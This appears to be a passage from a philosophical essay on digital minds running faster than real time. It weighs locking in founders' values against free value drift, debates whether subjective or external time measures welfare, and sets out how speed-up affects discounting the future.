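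Some views of morality strengthen the founders' position. Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), on whether people will ever agree on what makes the future good, describes a simple form of subjectivism in which one outcome is better than another exactly when you prefer it. A founder who held this view would consider any move away from her preferences a change for the worse. She could admit that her values were an accident of upbringing and still keep them, because any values she adopted instead would have causes too.

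Reducing Suffering's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* observes that medieval peasants might be horrified by modern irreligion and gender equality, and that early Christians would probably consider many liberal forms of Christianity heretical. If the peasants had made their values permanent, they would have prevented changes that most people now regard as improvements.

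Reducing Suffering adds that a civilization's values may drift a long way before it can lock them in. If engineers needed ten external years to build reliable safeguards, a society running 1,000 times faster than the outside world would go through ten thousand subjective years in that time. The safeguards might then protect values that the founders would have hated. Founders could avoid this by running the society slowly until the safeguards were ready.

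If a civilization succeeds only by keeping its founders' values, then one that lasts a billion years under different values has failed, and one that keeps a cruel founding creed has succeeded. The second conclusion is hard to accept unless the founders' approval is all that matters.

### Reflection and free development

Karnofsky uses the term "true dynamism" for a future that neither a government nor competition determines in advance, and in which people could still make important changes that nobody had predicted. He contrasts it with "full discretionary lock-in", where governments fix whatever they choose, and "predictable competitive dynamics", where competition rewards the most productive and aggressive minds.

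Such freedom might need permanent protection, through a rule against lock-in that is itself locked in. Karnofsky argues that open societies would keep getting chances to choose lock-in, while a society that had chosen it might never be able to reconsider.

In a 2018 Overcoming Bias post on value drift, Hanson argued that human culture can already produce a very wide range of values, with no obvious limit, and that emulations would inherit this flexibility. He saw no reason for people worried about value drift to focus on artificial intelligence. Someone who would not bind her grandchildren to her own values therefore needs a reason to bind emulations to them. C. S. Lewis made a related complaint in the 1940s, warning that a generation able to shape its descendants' values would have power over everyone who came after it.

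Hanson's comparison is less reassuring for minds that can edit themselves, because they could remove whatever limits human nature has placed on past changes in values.

People who welcome free development think the conditions for change should be stable. Residents need to be able to argue, learn what happened in the past and refuse edits to their minds. On this view, a civilization that protected these freedoms could count as a stable end state even if its values kept changing. A fixed constitution would not be enough if the rulers deleted its critics.

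### Would a long history improve values?

Free development is easier to welcome if it tends to improve people's values. In an essay, Forethought argues that even under reasonably good conditions, it is unlikely that most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it.

A virtual civilization could give people far more time for moral reflection. Forethought expects that advanced AI could let each person run billions of reflection processes, each simulating millions of years of thought. This would probably remove many errors of fact and reasoning, which cause much of today's moral disagreement. But people who start with different intuitions and trust different methods could still reach different conclusions. The essay compares them to two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions. They are still close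 together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles.

The random-walk model gives a similar result. If two societies start with the same values and drift independently, the typical gap between them after *τ* subjective years is

*σ* × √(2*τ*)

After ten external years at a speed-up of 1,000, the two are typically about 141*σ* apart.

People today may also agree less about values than they seem to. People with very different goals all want health and wealth, because these help with almost anything. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values satisfied preferences can both support curing a disease. With enough technology, the first might want to create minds in constant, uniform bliss, and the second might see little value in them because they would have few preferences left to satisfy.

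Social pressure also produces agreement. The president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, under intense pressure from the United States government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. If a fast society split into communities that rarely dealt with each other, much of this pressure would disappear.

Forethought is cautious about extrapolating from past moral progress, because people today judge history by their own values, which makes past changes look like improvements. The evidence that values have converged is also mixed. Forethought accepts that values have broadly shifted towards liberal ones as countries grew richer, but Jackson and Medvedev's analysis of the World Values Survey found that national values had grown further apart overall since 1981.

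Progress has also depended on oppressed people speaking up for themselves. Chickens cannot do this, and designers might create digital minds that never complain about servitude. If employers choose which minds to copy, the minds most likely to object might disappear first.

The essay is pessimistic whether or not moral truths exist. If they do, reflection may help people find them, but the truth might seem so alien that people would avoid learning it, or would accept it and carry on as before. If there are none, people must choose how to reflect, including how much to trust their first intuitions and how far they are willing to move from them, and must decide exactly which experiences are best. The argument is more convincing if there are no moral truths, because nothing would then lead different people to the same answers. If moral truths do exist, the argument relies on a guess about how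 strange they would seem.

A long history could also lead a society to stop reflecting. Forethought mentions ideas that people are likely to adopt if they merely consider them, and that then discourage further change. A society that lives through a million subjective years has more chances to encounter such an idea.

If people never fully agree, Forethought places most of its hope in trade. For example, one group could turn the Milky Way into an ordinary utopia, while a group that wanted as much happiness as possible took the other galaxies. Groups in a civilization with a fixed power supply would have no spare galaxies to divide, but they could still trade if they wanted different things, such as computing power now or later. They might also agree on lives that satisfied both sides, such as blissful and wise ones. Trade would be least useful between groups that each wanted all the available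 energy for something the other considered worthless.

Bargaining also makes threats possible. A faction could threaten to create millions of suffering minds unless others gave it more computing power. If suffering counts heavily against happiness, carrying out even a few such threats could outweigh most of the good in the society. Will MacAskill, who co-wrote the essay, once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be, and now puts it at 5 to 10%.

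### Does a fast century count as a century?

At a million times human speed, a century of oppression takes about 53 minutes of external time. If 50,000 minds live through it, together they endure five million years of oppression in subjective time, but only about five years in external time. The harm is a vast catastrophe if subjective time is the right measure, but far smaller if external time is.

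In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen disputes the view, which many people find obvious, that subjective time is what matters. He sets aside beliefs about duration, since a person in pain for six minutes is no better off for believing that it lasted five. For subjective time to matter, the pain would have to *feel* shorter or longer, and he examines two theories of what that means.

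One theory of subjective time is based on the speed of thought. People in car accidents often report that time slowed down, perhaps because their thoughts sped up relative to the events around them. Mogensen finds this a plausible account of the feeling, but he doesn't see why a pain of the same intensity should be worse just because the sufferer's other thoughts are moving faster. He also doubts that anyone could measure the amount of thought in two very different kinds of mind on the same scale.

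The other theory is that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that more frames make more subjective time. Some evidence supports such frames. People looking at a spinning disk under steady light sometimes see it turn backwards, as wheels do in films. Animals also differ in how finely they perceive time. Humans stop seeing a light flicker at about 60 flashes a second, but the pied flycatcher, a small bird, can still see it flicker at more than twice that rate.

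Mogensen objects that continuous experience also seems possible. If a mind's experience had no breaks, it might count as a single frame, and eight hours of pain would then be no worse than one second. Frames might matter if there were unconscious gaps between them, because faster frames could fill the gaps with more pain. But if each frame lasts *x* milliseconds and each gap *y*, this can make the pain worse by a factor of at most

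1 + *y* / *x*

If frames last 30 milliseconds and the gaps between them last 10, the pain could become at most a third worse. It could become a million times worse only if it initially filled about a millionth of the time. Even then, it would be worse because it filled more external time.

Defenders of subjective time often appeal to simulations. Mogensen imagines that tiny probes record the nervous system of a woman called Simone throughout her life. After her death, engineers run exact simulations of that life, some lasting decades and some less than an hour. Every run feels the same from the inside, so it seems each should be equally good for the person living it.

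He replies that "the same from inside" requires matching moments in one run with moments in another. Matching them by an external clock assumes that external time matters, while matching them by subjective time assumes that it doesn't. Allowing any matching would make the definition too loose, because a steady one-second pain would then be the same from inside as a two-second one. This is a good objection to that definition, but it doesn't support the use of external time, since the second pain is longer in both external and subjective time.

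Another defence is that every run carries out the same computation. Mogensen answers that abstract models of computation leave out how long each step takes, and that a complete account of experience might have to include that timing.

In *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a thesis published on the EA Forum, Kalish defends the speed-of-thought theory and argues that faster frames alone cannot speed up experience. If they could, a person whose brain handled a conversation at its usual pace might experience the conversation before it happened.

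To show why subjective time matters, Kalish borrows a game from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*. A player takes off a headset in an arcade and learns that the whole life she remembers was a game lasting a few minutes. She would hardly accept that decades of love and grief mattered only as much as a few minutes of any other game. She really had those experiences, unlike someone given false memories of them.

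Kalish's explanation depends on what wellbeing is for. On a "container view", people are places where value occurs, and it is natural to add up value over external time. On a "subject view", wellbeing matters because it happens to someone, so the total should depend on how much of the person's mental life it fills. If *E*(*t*) is how well the person is doing at external time *t*, and *T*′(*t*) is how fast her mental life is then unfolding, the totals are

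container view: ∫ *E*(*t*) d*t*

subject view: ∫ *E*(*t*) × *T*′(*t*) d*t*

For a mind running at a constant speed-up *s*, *T*′ equals *s*, so an hour of pain at a million times human speed counts as a million hours on the subject view.

Kalish put this idea to Mogensen, who replied that people may be their feelings rather than their thoughts, in which case faster thinking would not mean more of the person. Kalish answers that consciousness could be measured the way other mental activity is. A brain running twice as fast has twice as many neuron firings in an external minute, so perhaps it also has twice as much experience. Kalish finds this argument attractive but incomplete, and concedes that the process that sets the rate of consciousness may not be the one that makes time feel slow.

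Time would not feel slow to members of a sped-up virtual society, the way it can in a car accident, because their surroundings would speed up with them. The society would still contain more thoughts and experiences per external hour, and the dispute is over whether that makes its happiness and suffering count for more.

Whether internal change matters affects how a civilization should use its energy. The table shows how much experience the whole population has in one external year, assuming one gigawatt of power and 20 joules per subjective second.

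| Speed-up (*s*) | Population | Total in subjective time | Total in external time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 million | 50 million years | 50 million years |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 50 million years | 50,000 years |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 50 million years | 50 years |

If subjective time counts, speed makes no difference to the total amount of happiness or suffering. If external time counts, the same electricity produces far more of either in a large, slow population than in a small, fast one. It would also mean that a caretaker could make a headache a thousand times worse by running the sufferer at a thousandth of the speed, even though the sufferer would have exactly the same thoughts and sensations.

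That result is hard to believe, but it does not refute Mogensen, who asks for an explanation of why subjective time matters, not just an intuition that it does. A caretaker unsure who is right would still have reason to intervene. If she gave subjective time a 10% chance of being the right measure, the expected harm in the 53-minute century would be about 500,000 years of oppression. This assumes that a year of oppression is equally harmful on both views, which philosophers might dispute.

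### Discounting the future

The choice of clock also affects how much weight later events should get. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* says that future beings probably do not matter less, but donors should still discount the future because extinction, expropriation or value drift might stop their plans from working. Hanson's 2018 post adds in a parenthesis that altruistic discount rates should follow actual rates of change rather than "arbitrary external clocks".

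Discounting by subjective time instead of external time can make future help worth far less. Suppose a donor discounts by 1% a year and wants to help a virtual society one external year from now. In external time, the help keeps 99% of its value. If the society runs 1,000 times faster than the outside world, the help arrives after 1,000 subjective years, and discounting by 1% for each of those years reduces its value to about 1/23,000.

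Hanson's rule makes sense for risks that accumulate faster when the minds run faster, such as value drift, but not for every risk. The risk that a flood destroys the computers, for example, depends on how many external years pass. The two-part hazard model can handle both kinds. Its discount rate per external year is *s* × *a* + *b*, where *a* is the risk from causes that follow subjective time and *b* is the risk from causes that follow external time.

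Suppose that value drift has a 0.1% chance of ruining a project in each subjective year, and that hardware failure has a 1% chance in each external year. At human speed, the project has about a 99% chance of lasting one external year. At 1,000 times human speed, it has a 36% chance, and almost all of the danger comes from value drift.

What counts as ruin depends on what people want to preserve. A donor who insists on the founders' values would include nearly all value drift in *a*. One who welcomes free development would include only changes people had not freely chosen, and one who follows Ord would include only changes that might permanently close off a good future. The three donors could therefore use very different discount rates even if they agreed on every fact about the society.
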